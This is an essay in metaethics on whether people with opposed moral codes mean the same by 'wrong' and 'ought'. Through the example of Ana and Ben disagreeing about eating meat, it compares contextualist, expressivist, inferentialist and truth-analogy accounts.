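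Suppose Ana grew up among Ben's people and arrived at her code alone. On Dreier's version, her sentence "Eating meat is wrong" is still true. If her neighbours' norms set the standard, it is false, however carefully she has applied her own code. The community version therefore allows people to be mistaken about right and wrong even when they know the facts and their own attitudes. However, Ana may belong to a family, a town and a vegetarian society, and a defender of this version has to say which group's norms count.

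### Kratzer's rule for "ought"

Angelika Kratzer's semantics offers a more general theory of how context supplies a standard. Evers introduces it in *Moral Contextualism and the Problem of Triviality* with the sentence "Edward has to go to his cell." A guard might say this to give an order, and a detective might say it to state what the evidence shows about Edward's movements. "Must", "may" and "ought" also have many such pairs of seemingly unrelated uses, and the same pairs occur in many other languages. It would be a remarkable coincidence if all these languages had independently given one word two unrelated meanings, as English has with "bank".

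"Ought" also has too many uses to list. Worsnip mentions what one ought to do according to British, French or Japanese etiquette, American or ancient Roman law, and the morality of the Mafia. "Ought" can hardly have a separate meaning for each of these, any more than "I" has a separate meaning for each speaker.

Kratzer gives the word a single rule and lets the context supply two things. One is a body of information that the conversation takes for granted. The possibilities consistent with it are the live ones. The other is a standard that ranks the live possibilities from best to worst. Then:

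"A ought to do X" is true if and only if A does X in **all** the top-ranked live possibilities.

"A may do X" is true if and only if A does X in **some** of the top-ranked live possibilities.

Suppose Ben keeps hens and has promised to cook dinner for a friend. He can keep the promise or break it, and he can cook lentils or kill a hen, so there are four live possibilities. Both codes forbid breaking promises, but only Ana's forbids killing hens for food. For simplicity, assume each code ranks a possibility higher the fewer breaches of that code it contains.

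| Possibility | Breaches of Ana's code | Breaches of Ben's code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ben keeps his promise and serves lentils. | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Ben keeps his promise and serves a hen. | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Ben breaks his promise and eats lentils alone. | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Ben breaks his promise and eats a hen alone. | 2 | 1 |

Ana says, "Ben ought not to kill a hen." She speaks truly, because possibility 1 is the best by her code, and Ben spares the hens in it. Possibilities 1 and 2 are tied for best by Ben's code, and he kills a hen in possibility 2. So Ben also speaks truly when he denies that he ought not to kill a hen. He can also truly say, "I may kill a hen," because he kills one in one of the best possibilities.

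Ana and Ben have used the same rule but expressed different contents. Ana asserts that Ben spares the hens in every live possibility that ranks highest by her code. Ben denies that he spares them in every live possibility that ranks highest by his. The contents would still differ if both codes gave the same verdict. For example, if the friend had a dangerous allergy to chicken, serving a hen would breach Ben's code as well as Ana's.

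The information the speakers take for granted also matters. If Ana and Ben both assumed that Ben would kill a hen whatever happened, only possibilities 2 and 4 would be live. Ben kills a hen in both, so "Ben ought to kill a hen" would be true even by Ana's code. Worsnip notes that this is a general oddity of the theory. To get sensible results, we have to keep all of Ben's options among the live possibilities.

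Contextualists extend their treatment of the verb "ought" to the adjective "wrong". In the simplest version, an act is wrong when nobody does it in any of the possibilities that the relevant moral standard ranks highest. Ana's claim that it is wrong for Ben to kill a hen then has the content we have just worked out.

None of this shows that the *moral* standard varies from speaker to speaker. Silk says that the dispute about contextualism starts only once we know that the speakers are talking about morality and not, say, etiquette. Kratzer's rule would work just as well if every moral use of the word relied on the same ranking. The rule specifies how to use a standard that the context has supplied, but not how the context supplies it.

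### Ends and probabilities

In later work Finlay replaced the ranking with an end, a possible state of affairs that someone might aim at. As Evers reports the theory, "A ought to do X" is short for "In order that E, A ought to do X", where E is the end. The longer sentence means that, given that E comes about, it is most likely that A does X.

If Ben ought to leave at nine in order to catch his train, then, given that he catches it, he most likely leaves at nine. This "ought" isn't moral, but the same analysis applies to moral claims. Suppose Ana's end is that no animal dies for food. Given that no animal dies for food this evening, Ben certainly doesn't kill a hen for dinner, so relative to Ana's end he ought not to kill one. Ben's end may instead be that everyone gets what he has promised them. If, given that end, he is as likely to cook one dish as the other, then it is false that he ought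 not to kill a hen relative to it. The analysis also covers the "ought" of expectation, which involves no end. Given what we know about the traffic, the guests are most likely here by now, so they ought to be here.

Finlay therefore doesn't need a special moral meaning of "ought", but he must explain why moral remarks usually express the speaker's attitude while remarks about trains often don't. In *Value and Implicature* he explains this by conversational implicature, which is information that hearers infer from the fact that someone made a remark, though the remark doesn't literally state it. If Ana says that Ben ought not to kill a hen and doesn't mention any end, her audience will infer that she cares about the end she has in mind.

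A speaker can cancel an implicature. In one of Silk's examples, a speaker says that Dwayne has to be home by ten, then calls his parents stupid and adds that she would stay out if she were him. She describes the parents' rule without endorsing it. On Finlay's theory, Ana could describe a moral requirement in the same way. On Dreier's theory, the connection to motivation is much harder to cancel, because he builds it into the character of the word.

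### Whose standard counts?

If the speaker's own standard counts, Ana can know that eating meat is wrong because she knows what her code forbids. But this version faces the objection that she and Ben no longer disagree. If the standard belongs to a group that includes them both, they can contradict each other, but Ana would have to learn Ben's moral views before she was entitled to make a moral claim. Silk points out that ordinary speakers don't wait for this; people call things wrong in front of strangers.

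Many contextualists, including Finlay and Silk, therefore prefer a flexible rule on which the conversation determines the relevant standard. This would be the society's code at a meeting of Ana's vegetarian society, and might be Ben's code at his dinner table.

Silk raises a problem for the flexible rule too. If you and I are facing three women we don't know and I say, "She won a medal," you will want to know which woman I mean, and my remark is defective until I tell you. But if I say that, morally speaking, Sally must give to charity, you probably won't ask which moral norms I mean, even if nothing in the conversation has singled any out. If "must" needs a standard in the way that "she" needs a woman, it is hard to see why listeners would accept the moral claim without asking which standard is meant.

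All these versions have trouble with reports of what people think. Brogaard (2008), in *Moral Contextualism and Moral Relativism*, considers cases where the reporter and the person reported on have different standards. Suppose Ben says, "Ana thinks that eating meat is wrong." If Ben's own standard determines the content of "wrong", he has said that Ana thinks eating meat violates Ben's code. His report is plainly correct, even though Ana doesn't think that.

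A contextualist might reply that "wrong" takes its standard from Ana when it appears in a report about her. Ana knows that her own code forbids eating meat, so on this view Ben should be willing to say, "Ana knows that eating meat is wrong." But he will refuse, because saying so would mean agreeing with her that it is wrong. Silk also doubts that such reports are about codes at all. We can say that a baby who has learned not to put his fingers in an electrical outlet knows he shouldn't, although he has no beliefs about anybody's norms.

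Silk replies that familiar context-dependent expressions sometimes behave in the same way. Amanda, a racist, and Billy are looking after three children. Two of them, both white, are laughing, and the third, Nick, isn't laughing. Amanda says, "The children are laughing," and leaves Nick out because he isn't white. Billy can accept that Amanda *thinks* the children are laughing, but he won't say that she *knows* it, since that would mean going along with her in ignoring Nick. So Ben's refusal is compatible with context-dependence, but Silk accepts that a contextualist still has to explain why such refusals are normal with "wrong" and unusual with "the children".

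People also take back what they said when their moral views change, as Brogaard points out. If Ben becomes a vegetarian and someone reminds him that he used to call eating meat acceptable, he will probably say that he was mistaken, not that he was right by the standard he had then. By contrast, someone who called Michael Jordan tall and later denied it in a conversation about basketball players would explain that he had only meant tall for a man. A contextualist can reply that Ben is rejecting his old code, not assessing his old sentence, but "I was mistaken" is an odd way to reject a code.

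### The accepted standard and the correct one

In all the versions so far, the standard is one that somebody actually accepts. Worsnip calls this parochial contextualism, and thinks it makes it too easy for moral remarks to be true. On this view, an evil man whose code requires evil acts speaks truly when he says that he ought to commit them. Any of us could make all our moral remarks true by accepting a suitable code. This would change only which propositions our remarks expressed, not whether any proposition was true, but Worsnip still finds it unacceptable. He thinks the problem remains even if contextualists can explain how people with different codes disagree, because the evil man's remark would still be true.

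Contextualists can avoid this by holding that speakers can refer to a standard they haven't identified. On what Worsnip calls aspirational contextualism, anyone who uses the moral "ought" intends to talk about what the objectively correct moral standard requires, whatever that standard turns out to be. Similarly, people who ask what they ought to do in light of all the facts can mean all the facts without knowing what they all are. Ralph Wedgwood and Janice Dowell both hold views of this sort.

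Suppose the correct standard protects animals and agrees with Ana's code about the hens. When Ben talks about what he ought to do, the context now supplies the correct standard, so the ranking in the column for Ana's code applies to his remark too. His claim that he may kill a hen is false, even though he has followed his own code perfectly. Ana's "ought" and Ben's have the same content, provided both take the same possibilities to be live.

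Contextualism about the word is therefore compatible with one shared moral content, and so with invariantism. Silk agrees that if a universal moral standard is correct, every moral context may supply it. This would be a fact about morality, not about the conventional meaning of "ought". But aspirational contextualism also has the main problem of the univocal view, because its defenders have to explain why Ben's idea of "the correct moral standard" should pick out the same standard as Ana's.

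If there is no correct standard, then on one way of applying Kratzer's rule, nothing ranks the four possibilities, and they all tie for first place. Ben kills a hen in two of them, so it is false that he ought not to, and true that he may. By the same reasoning, he may break his promise. This would confirm the popular idea that if there is no objective morality, everything is permitted. Worsnip notes that most philosophers who believe there are no moral truths reject that idea, and would prefer to treat the claim that Ben may kill a hen as just as faulty as the claim that he ought not to. They can say that both claims presuppose a correct standard, and that neither is true if there isn't one.

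Worsnip thinks that some moral remarks are parochial and others aspirational. People use "ought" for local rules of etiquette and for chess rules, so he sees no principled reason why they couldn't also use it for local moral rules. On his "ecumenical" view, which kind a remark is depends on what the speaker intends. Ben speaks truly if he means only that his community's code permits killing hens, but he may be speaking falsely if he means that killing them is objectively permissible.

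This seems right for speakers who have a clear intention. But Ana may never have asked herself whether she means her own code or the correct one. She believes her code *is* the correct one, so she doesn't need to choose between them in everyday remarks. If her code turned out to be mistaken, her intentions might not settle whether "Eating meat is wrong" was true when she said it.

### Do basic principles become trivial?

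Jonas Olson, who defends an error theory on which moral claims are never true, also objects that contextualism makes basic moral principles trivial. Evers illustrates the objection with John Stuart Mill, who held that you ought to maximise happiness. If this was Mill's most basic moral principle, the standard he judged by was presumably utilitarianism. On Kratzer's semantics, he was then saying that you maximise happiness in all the possibilities that best satisfy the demand to maximise happiness. On Finlay's, he was saying that, given that you maximise happiness, you most likely maximise happiness. Nobody would bother to deny either claim, but many philosophers deny utilitarianism.

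Ana has the same problem if the ban on killing animals for food is a basic principle of her code. "By a code that forbids killing animals for food, it is wrong to kill animals for food" is hardly worth saying. Her judgements about particular cases can still be informative, since she may need to find out whether a dessert contains gelatine. But it is implausible that her principle is true merely because it repeats itself. The objection is not to necessary truth as such, since many people who think arbitrary torture is wrong also think that it couldn't have been otherwise. Brogaard has a similar worry about the sentence "My moral standards are correct", which on a contextualist account would be true in all circumstances.

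Evers replies that realists and error theorists face the problem equally. They also need an account of "ought" that fits its use outside morality, and the best accounts relate it to a standard or something similar. Suppose utilitarianism is the one correct morality. A realist who says that you ought to maximise happiness is then relating maximising happiness to a standard that consists of the demand to do so, and her claim is as trivial as Mill's.

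She might prefer a less revealing standard, such as "Do whatever the moral reasons favour." Evers doubts that she can use it to explain "ought", because a reason is plausibly a fact that explains why someone ought to do something, and the account would then be circular. If he is wrong, contextualists can use the same standard and avoid the problem too.

Evers also thinks the problem can be solved. A speaker can refer to a standard by a description that doesn't reveal its content, such as "the most fundamental moral standards". It isn't obvious that these require you to maximise happiness, even if they do. In the same way, someone may not realise that furze is gorse. Besides, hardly any ordinary speakers know that "ought" expresses a relation to a standard, so we shouldn't expect them to notice when a claim is trivial.

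This is a good answer to the charge that contextualism makes basic principles look obvious, but it works less well for parochial contextualists than for realists. Philosophers who reject Mill's principle must doubt something. If Mill was talking about the correct moral standard, they can doubt that it requires us to maximise happiness. If he was talking about the standard he himself accepted, they could only doubt whether he was a utilitarian.

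## The expressivist view: a shared attitude or use, not a shared property

Realists and contextualists agree that "wrong" stands for a property of acts, but disagree about whether it stands for the same property when Ana and Ben use it. Expressivists explain the meaning of moral sentences by the attitudes people express with them, rather than by a property that "wrong" stands for. On such views, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, to judge that eating meat is wrong is to have an attitude towards it, such as dislike, rather than a belief about it.

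A word can keep one meaning without naming a property. Suppose two football fans shout "Hooray!" at the same match, one when the home side scores and the other when the visitors do. They mean the same thing by the word because they both use it to cheer, even though it doesn't name a feature that all the goals share. If "wrong" works like this, Ana and Ben can mean the same thing by it however much their codes differ.

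### The missionary and the cannibals

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare defended an early view of this kind in *The Language of Morals* (1952). In his best-known argument for it, a missionary lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book that gives him their word for "good". The translation is correct because the islanders use their word as English speakers use "good", as their most general adjective for commending things. The missionary applies the word to people who are meek and gentle and don't collect scalps, while the cannibals apply it to people who are bold and burly and collect more scalps than average. They find his choices very strange, but they understand him because they know he is commending these people.

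Hare then supposes that "good" stands for a quality, as "red" does. The missionary's word would mean, among other things, "doing no murder", and the cannibals' word would mean something about scalps, so the two words wouldn't be synonyms. The missionary wouldn't be disagreeing with the cannibals by calling gentle people good when they called scalp collectors good. Hare thinks that they clearly do disagree, and that this is why the missionary can use the cannibals' word to teach them Christian morals. He concludes that "good" isn't primarily the name of a quality in either language. According to *The Hare-Horgan-Timmons argument against descriptivism*, he later renamed the argument the "Reductio ad Absurdum of Descriptivism".

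Hare accounts for the case by separating two kinds of meaning. The evaluative meaning of "good" is its use for commending, which is constant. Its descriptive meaning is the criteria people use to apply it, which vary between groups and between kinds of things. For example, a good strawberry is sweet and a good knife is sharp. Even if you don't know what makes a cricket bat good, you can tell that someone who calls a bat good is commending it.

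Hare treats the evaluative meaning as primary, partly because reformers can use it to change the criteria. He also imagines that if the missionary succeeds, the islanders might, after a generation or two, use "good" merely to describe whatever the Sermon on the Mount recommends. They would then have forgotten that they once used the word to commend things, and their opinions about goodness would no longer affect what they did.

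The same division applies to "wrong". Ana and Ben both use it to condemn, so its evaluative meaning is the same for both, but only Ana's criteria for applying it include killing an animal.

The story is a version of Moore's argument from contradiction, and it depends just as heavily on the impression that the missionary and the islanders disagree. Plunkett and Sundell would say that they could disagree even if their words had different meanings. A realist could also grant that the two words guide choices in the same way and still ask whether they are true of the same people, a question that Eklund (2012) examines at length in *Alternative Normative Concepts*. Commending also isn't always moral. If the islanders admire scalp collectors only as we admire champion weightlifters, the missionary has misunderstood them. So Hare's successors have had to explain both how people can disagree in attitude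 and which attitudes are moral.

### Cinema or symphony

Fifteen years before Hare's book, Stevenson's *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* described how people can disagree without contradicting each other about any fact. One friend says, "Let's go to the cinema," but the other wants to go to the symphony. Neither has said anything true or false, but they disagree. Stevenson calls this disagreement in interest, which occurs when one person has a favourable interest in something, another has an unfavourable interest in it, and neither is content to leave the other's interest as it is. The friends can still give reasons. One points out that a Greta Garbo film is showing, and the other replies that Toscanini is conducting Beethoven. Each mentions these facts in the hope of changing what the other wants.

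Stevenson thinks that moral disagreement is of this kind, because people mainly use moral language to influence attitudes, not to report them. He says the difference is like that between irrigating a desert and describing one. One of his examples is a munitions maker who declares that war is a good thing. If the man were only reporting his own approval, he would have no need to insist, since nobody doubts it. If he were reporting that most people approve, he would have to back down on learning that they don't, whereas in fact he might insist all the more.

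Stevenson distinguishes a speaker's purpose on a particular occasion from a word's emotive meaning, so the point of a moral remark can be to influence people without its meaning changing with every speaker's purposes. A word's emotive meaning is its lasting tendency, acquired through the history of its use, to produce or result from certain feelings. For example, "old maid" and "elderly spinster" describe the same woman, but she will hear contempt in "old maid" even if the speaker intended none. Stevenson counts such a tendency as part of a word's meaning only if it exists for everyone who speaks the language and persists from one situation to the next. So "wrong" can have one emotive meaning for all English speakers, even though they use it to condemn different things.

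He also thinks codes differ because people influence their own community more than distant ones. People in a community praise and blame one another, and this spreads their attitudes until most of them feel much the same.

Stevenson thinks no rational method can settle some moral disagreements, which will trouble many people. He imagines a sympathetic man and a cold one who disagree about whether a public dole would be good, and who might go on disagreeing even after discovering all its effects. The sympathetic man might still move the other by vividly describing how the poor suffer. Ana and Ben also agree on the facts, so on Stevenson's view Ana can't prove Ben wrong, though she can try to change his attitude by taking him to a slaughterhouse.

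His definition also leaves out some disagreements. Suppose Ben never eats meat and doesn't care whether anyone else does. He has no favourable interest in eating it, yet he disagrees with Ana when he says that it isn't wrong. In a similar case from Björnsson, one person thinks it would be better if someone acted in a certain way, while another thinks that acting and not acting are morally equal and doesn't care which happens. They clearly disagree, though the second person has nothing against the outcome the first prefers.

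### Norms for guilt, and plans

On Allan Gibbard's account, as Warren (2018) summarises it in *Building bridges with words*, to make a moral judgement is to endorse or reject the rationality of feeling guilt or resentment about an act. When Ana says that eating meat is wrong, she expresses acceptance of norms on which it makes sense for meat-eaters to feel guilty and for others to resent them. Ben disagrees by rejecting those norms, which he can do even if he is indifferent to whether anyone eats meat. Ana may be too fond of Ben to resent him and still think that resentment would be warranted.

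Gibbard later put the point in terms of plans. Schroeder (2018), in *Convergence in Plan*, explains that on this view a person's moral judgements reflect choices about how to respond to possible situations, including ones she will never face. Ana can plan for the case in which she is Ben, with his upbringing and his appetite. Her plan for that case is to leave the roast alone, and to feel guilty if she doesn't. Ben's plan for the same case permits him to eat it with a clear conscience. The two plans conflict because nobody could adopt both. There would be no such conflict if Ana and Ben ordered different dishes in a restaurant, because each would be choosing only for themselves.

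On both versions, "wrong" means the same thing to the two of them because they use it to express the same kind of state. Neither version explains the word's meaning in terms of cows or persons.

### One meaning before and after "if"

Before expressivists can show that "wrong" keeps its meaning from one code to another, they have to show that it keeps its meaning from one line of an argument to the next. Consider this one:

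1. Eating meat is wrong.
2. If eating meat is wrong, then buying meat is wrong.
3. So buying meat is wrong.

Ben can accept line 2 even though he has nothing against eating meat or buying it, so the words "eating meat is wrong" don't condemn eating meat there. If the meaning of "wrong" were its use to condemn, the word would mean one thing in line 1 and another after "if" in line 2, and the argument would be invalid because it equivocates. But the argument is obviously valid. This is the Frege-Geach problem, which Peter Geach raised by drawing on a point of Gottlob Frege's.

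Merely expressive words don't behave like this. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) points out that moral language seems much more like descriptive language than like "ouch!" or "hurrah!" You can't say, "If hurrah for the home side, then hurrah for its manager." Hare's comparison with commands has the same difficulty. According to Chrisman's *Two Nondescriptivist Views of Normative and Evaluative Statements* (2018), Hare thought that "The kids ought to clean up the park" works somewhat like an order, which takes the description of an act and prescribes that someone make it true. But we can say that someone *believes* the kids ought to clean up the park, or that the kids *might* be obliged to, and we can't put an order in either position.

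The main reply is to explain the meaning of a sentence by the combinations of attitudes it rules out, whether or not anyone is asserting it. Gibbard imagines people who have made up their minds about everything. On the two questions in our argument, such people could condemn:

- both eating and buying meat
- eating meat but not buying it
- buying meat but not eating it
- neither

Accepting line 1 rules out the last two combinations, and accepting line 2 rules out the second. Only the first is left, and people with that combination of attitudes accept line 3. In both lines, the words "eating meat is wrong" separate those who condemn eating meat from those who don't. The words also separate people in the same way for Ana and Ben, since both would sort the four combinations identically.

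Schroeder explains how expressivists can then speak of validity in the ordinary sense. They first show that the meanings of the words commit every rational thinker to accepting, or at least not denying, that an argument of this form can't have true premises and an untrue conclusion. Since expressivists are trying to be rational thinkers themselves, they can assert it too. Philosophers still dispute whether this approach works for every construction that contains moral words. Negation is a recurring worry, because failing to condemn eating meat is not the same as judging it permissible. The people Gibbard imagines have made up their minds about everything, so if they don't condemn it, they judge it permissible. But an expressivist still has to explain the difference for people who haven't made up their minds.

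### Uses that take no side

Outside conditionals, too, people use moral words without expressing an attitude. An anti-capitalist might say that one ought to put profit before fairness, and then ask whether anyone should really do so. Her first remark describes what capitalist values require, and she has no intention of following them. If "ought" gets its meaning from its practical role, it is puzzling that the word seems to mean the same thing when it has no such role. Pekka Väyrynen calls this the problem of diverse uses, and Toppinen and Venesmaa take the example from him in *Unified (Enough) Metasemantics for Expressivists*.

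In 1936 A. J. Ayer answered, in effect, that an ethical word doesn't always mean the same thing. He distinguished "normative" ethical words, which express feelings, from "descriptive" ones, which look the same but report the morals of some group. Toppinen and Venesmaa reject this as not credible because the same range of uses turns up in many languages. Contextualists look for a single rule for the same reason.

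They propose instead to separate what "ought" means from why it means that. The word can follow Kratzer's rule about top-ranked possibilities in all its uses. An "ought"-sentence about etiquette has the meaning this rule gives it because it expresses a belief about what certain standards require, while one used in deciding what to do has that meaning because it expresses a practical state of mind. Expressivism is then a theory about the second explanation only.

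Daniel Wodak has two objections to this kind of view. First, if beliefs can explain what "ought" means in some uses, it would be simpler to let them explain it in all uses. Second, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if two states as different as a belief and a desire gave one word exactly the same meaning. Toppinen and Venesmaa reply to the first objection that a simple theory is no use unless it explains everything it should, including why people who accept opposite "ought"-sentences usually disagree. They think the second objection is devastating for any theory on which practical "ought"-sentences express only a desire-like attitude.

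They therefore favour *relational expressivism*. Suppose Alex, a utilitarian, and Blue, a follower of Kant, both accept that we ought to ban Nazi symbols. Alex opposes whatever fails to maximise happiness, and believes that allowing the symbols would fail to do so. Blue opposes whatever is incompatible with Kant's basic moral principle, and believes that allowing the symbols would be incompatible with it. Their attitudes and beliefs differ, but each opposes whatever has a certain feature and believes that allowing the symbols has it. "We ought to ban Nazi symbols" expresses this shared pattern. Because the pattern includes a belief about what some standard requires, it resembles the state of mind behind a remark about etiquette, which makes it less surprising that "ought" has the same meaning in moral and etiquette claims.

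This resembles Hare's division between a constant meaning and varying criteria. It differs from the forms of contextualism on which Alex's claim would be about the utilitarian standard and Blue's about the Kantian one. For Toppinen and Venesmaa, the context settles only that the two are talking about what to do, and they still have to argue about which standard is right.

Toppinen and Venesmaa admit that they haven't explained exactly how the structure of a state of mind gives a sentence its meaning. Their reply also concedes to Väyrynen and Wodak that if beliefs about standards supply the structure that Kratzer's rule describes, the attitude isn't needed to supply it. The case for including the attitude depends on whether it explains disagreement and motivation better than a belief could.

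### Which attitude is the moral one?

Alex and Blue both "oppose" certain actions, but people also oppose bad films and bad football. Björnsson and McPherson (2014), in *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists*, point out that a fan who boos her team for playing badly needn't disagree with someone who thinks the team morally beyond reproach. Expressivists therefore have to say which attitude is the moral one. Alexander Miller calls this the moral attitude problem. It is hard because a good answer has to exclude the fan and the film critic but include everyone who seems to be making a moral judgement.

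Stevenson distinguished moral approval from liking by how we react when its object does badly. We are disappointed if we only like it, but indignant or shocked if we morally approve of it. He called this distinction rough, and opera lovers can indeed be indignant about a new production. Gibbard's answer is narrower, because it ties moral judgement to whether someone should feel guilty. A critic who hates a film doesn't usually think that its director should feel guilty. But Warren asks what we should say about someone from a culture in which morality is mainly a matter of shame, or someone whose judgement is about whether disgust is appropriate.

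Suppose Ana comes from a culture of shame. When she calls eating meat wrong, she endorses feeling ashamed of it. When Ben says it isn't wrong, he rejects feeling guilty about it. Those positions are compatible, since it could make sense to feel shame about something without feeling guilt. If the attitude fixes the meaning, then Ana and Ben don't actually disagree. Expressivism therefore faces much the same problem as contextualism, though Hare's story was supposed to show that it wouldn't.

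Amoralists are another difficulty. An amoralist sincerely says that eating meat is wrong, but has no inclination to avoid it and sees no reason for guilt. Hare thought that such people use "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what others call wrong, and some of them probably do. But an amoralist might argue with Ana about whether eating oysters is wrong and defend an answer that nobody around him accepts, so he can't just be reporting what others think. Expressivists could include shame by broadening the attitude to opposition in general, but this would also include the film critic again and still exclude the amoralist.

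Merli (2008), in *Expressivism and the Limits of Moral Disagreement*, argues that expressivists can't escape this dilemma, and gives a method for producing counterexamples to theories of moral judgement. The method is to find the one feature that a theory treats as essential, then describe someone who lacks it but is otherwise like people who make moral judgements. This person will usually still seem to judge that things are wrong, and to disagree with the rest of us about them, because we recognise moral judgements by a cluster of features, any one of which can be missing.

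Warren points out that the recipe works against theories of every kind. It needs only a theory that chooses one feature, and the accounts of Ana and Ben so far have mostly done that:

| What the theory makes essential | Someone who lacks it but still seems to judge that eating meat is wrong |
|---|---|
| Norms for guilt and resentment (Gibbard) | A person whose community knows shame but not guilt |
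| The speaker's own motivations (Dreier) | An amoralist who orders a steak without a qualm |
| An intention to refer to the correct moral standard (aspirational contextualism) | A person who condemns eating meat but thinks all moral standards are local customs |
| A link between the word and one particular property (some realists) | A person whose community uses its word to condemn, but whose word is linked to a different property |

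A theorist can always reply that the person in the right-hand column isn't making a moral judgement. This may be reasonable for any single row, but it becomes less convincing with each additional row, since the people described seem able to argue with us.

The natural response is to stop looking for one essential feature. Björnsson describes proposals on which a judgement counts as moral if it is similar enough to normal moral judgements. On these proposals, people apply the label loosely because this helps them align their attitudes. This fits the way we talk, but Nicholas Sturgeon objected that if two people share neither a property nor an attitude, it is hard to say what they are disagreeing about.

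### Rules of inference

Warren hopes to avoid the moral attitude problem by leaving attitudes out of the theory of meaning. He starts from Robert Brandom's view that the meaning of a claim depends on its place in a network of inferences. A piece of wood is a knight in chess because of the moves the rules allow it. Similarly, "Eating meat is wrong" gets its meaning from the considerations that would justify saying it and from what follows once someone has said it. Ana might support the claim by saying that animals are sentient and that we should avoid harming sentient creatures. Once she has made the claim, she should stop eating meat, and she may blame friends who keep eating it. Two speakers mean the same by "wrong" if the same rules of inference govern their use of it.

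But if the rules are just the inferences each speaker is disposed to make, Merli's recipe works again. In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus says that justice is the advantage of the stronger, and he admires unjust people. He and Socrates draw very different conclusions from the claim that an act is just. If those inferences fixed what each of them meant by "just", they wouldn't be disagreeing about justice.

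The rules might instead be the ones a community holds its members to. Someone who doesn't know that pawns can capture *en passant* is still playing chess, only badly, because the rule applies to him anyway. In the same way, Thrasymachus and the amoralist mean what everyone else means, because the public rules apply to them too, whatever inferences they tend to make.

This works for eccentric individuals but not for whole communities. Warren quotes a verse from Leviticus that prescribes death for men who have sex with men. Modern readers think they disagree with it. Yet its author probably wasn't breaking the rules of his community, which would have accepted justifications that we reject, such as that a vengeful God abhors homosexuality. If each community makes its own rules, our word "wrong" and his corresponding word have different meanings. If some further rules govern both communities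 regardless of how they use their words, Warren would have to explain what those rules are and how anyone could know them. Realists face the same kind of question about moral facts, and Warren had hoped to avoid it.

His solution is that when people call two words synonymous, they are prescribing how to treat the words rather than describing a fact about them. They are licensing speakers to carry inferences over from one word to the other. Suppose Ben speaks a foreign language, and Ana has to decide whether to translate his reply as "Eating meat is not wrong." If she does, she invites him into an argument in which each of them has to give reasons and answer the other's. If she refuses, her only ways of influencing him are bribery, trickery, threats and force. She therefore has a good reason to choose the translation. Warren compares the rules of language to those of a casual game of football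 on a beach, where the players work out the rules as they go along.

### Does this explain shared meaning or recommend assuming it?

Warren expects the objection that he set out to say when two people's words have the same meaning, but has instead said when it makes sense to treat them as if they did. He replies that this begs the question, because it assumes that something in the world must make claims about meaning true. Deflationists about truth deny that all true statements share a deep property, and Warren takes a similar view of meaning. He thinks that once we know when it makes sense to treat two people as disagreeing, there is nothing left to explain.

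This is hard to accept. Suppose Ana's phrasebook translates a word from a fishing village as "wrong", but the villagers use it for whatever brings bad luck at sea. If she follows the phrasebook, she may persuade them to stop killing animals, which she would consider an excellent result, but it would still be a mistranslation. Warren could reply that her policy would soon fail, because the villagers also apply the word to whistling on deck and never blame anyone for it. That is true, but the policy would fail because of how the villagers use the word, and it is natural to think that the same facts about use already make the translation wrong.

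Warren himself appeals to a fact of this sort. He treats distant speakers' words as synonymous with ours because they use them, as we do, to coordinate the behaviour of creatures who are both social and selfish. If this shared purpose made the words synonymous, it would explain their shared meaning, but the explanation would be open to counterexamples built on Merli's recipe. Warren avoids the counterexamples by treating the shared purpose only as a reason to *count* the words as synonymous, but this leaves their shared meaning unexplained.

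His proposal may also lead to a regress. On his view, whether Ana and Ben mean the same by "wrong" is a question about how they ought to treat each other's words. If Ben's code gives no weight to arguing with outsiders, he may conclude that he ought not to treat his "wrong" and Ana's as synonyms, while Ana concludes that she ought to. We could then ask whether they mean the same by "ought".

Gibbard came to hold a similar view, on which claims about meaning express plans for using words. Schroeder raises a puzzle about it. The claim that "steal" means to give a gift would express only a plan for using "steal". Yet the claim strikes us as absurd, and almost nobody disagrees with us about what the word means. People disagree far more about moral questions, so anyone who thinks that moral claims and claims about meaning are both practical has to explain why we agree so much more about meaning.

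Ana and Ben may not need Warren's last step if they learned English in the same community. Its members hold them both to public rules: people who call an act wrong should be ready to give reasons, should avoid doing it, and may blame others who do it. That could give them a shared meaning without any prescription about synonymy, but only if the rules leave out the inferences that Ana and Ben dispute. Ana infers that an act is wrong from the fact that it kills an animal for food. She and Ben follow different rules if this inference is one of the rules for "wrong" as she uses it, but they may follow the same ones if it is just one of her moral opinions. Hare made this distinction when he separated evaluative meaning from criteria, and an inferential account needs some way to make it too.

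## The comparison with "true" and "false"

Suppose Ana thinks a well is safe to drink from, and Ben thinks it isn't. Ana calls "The well is safe" true and Ben calls it false, but nobody concludes that they mean different things by "true". The word doesn't mean "what I believe", even though people apply it to exactly what they believe. Perhaps "wrong" works the same way. Ana's moral code would then guide how she applies "wrong", as her beliefs guide how she applies "true", without being part of what she means by it.

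Segal, in *Truth*, quotes a similar comparison from Gottlob Frege, who wrote that "true" indicates the aim of logic as "good" indicates that of ethics. People can share an aim and disagree about what achieves it. As an argument, the comparison goes like this:

1. People with opposed beliefs mean the same by "true", which doesn't mean "what I believe".
2. We know this because people can be mistaken, change their minds and contradict one another about what is true.
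3. They can also be mistaken, change their minds and contradict one another about what is right.
4. So people with opposed codes may mean the same by "right", which needn't mean "what my code allows".

"True" doesn't mean "what I believe". If it did, Ana couldn't be mistaken about the well, and she would have no reason to test the water once she had made up her mind. If a laboratory then found bacteria in it, she would have to say that "The well is safe" had been true until she read the report, but in fact she would say that she had been mistaken. And when Ben answers "That's not true", he is talking about the water, not Ana's opinion. People treat moral claims similarly. They worry that their moral views may be mistaken, take back what they said when those views change, and answer "That's not true" when someone calls an act wrong.

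### Thinking so and being so

Wei Dai gives a short version of the argument in a comment on Sawin's *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, an online essay about the word "ought". Sawin wants readers to feel that "I ought to do X" means something, and that it doesn't mean "I think I ought to do X" or "I would think so if I were smarter". Dai compares this with calling a mathematical statement true, which doesn't mean that the speaker thinks it is true, or would think so if smarter. One reason to suspect that "ought" is about the speaker is that nobody can point to anything else it is about. The comparison with mathematics addresses this suspicion better than the one with wells, because nobody can point to a number either.

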